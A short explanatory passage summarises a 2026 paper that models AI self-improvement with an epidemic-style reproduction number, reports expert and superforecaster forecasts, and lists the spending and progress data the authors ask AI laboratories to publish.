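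*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether AI improvements are compounding. It defines a reproduction number for AI, like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1 if enough money and compute come from outside, and it can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up.

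Forecasts reflect this uncertainty. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR survey gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. To narrow the range, Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances AI produces, how much they spend on data, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI. Separating model-written data from other data in the spending figures would give the first direct measure of what traces contribute.
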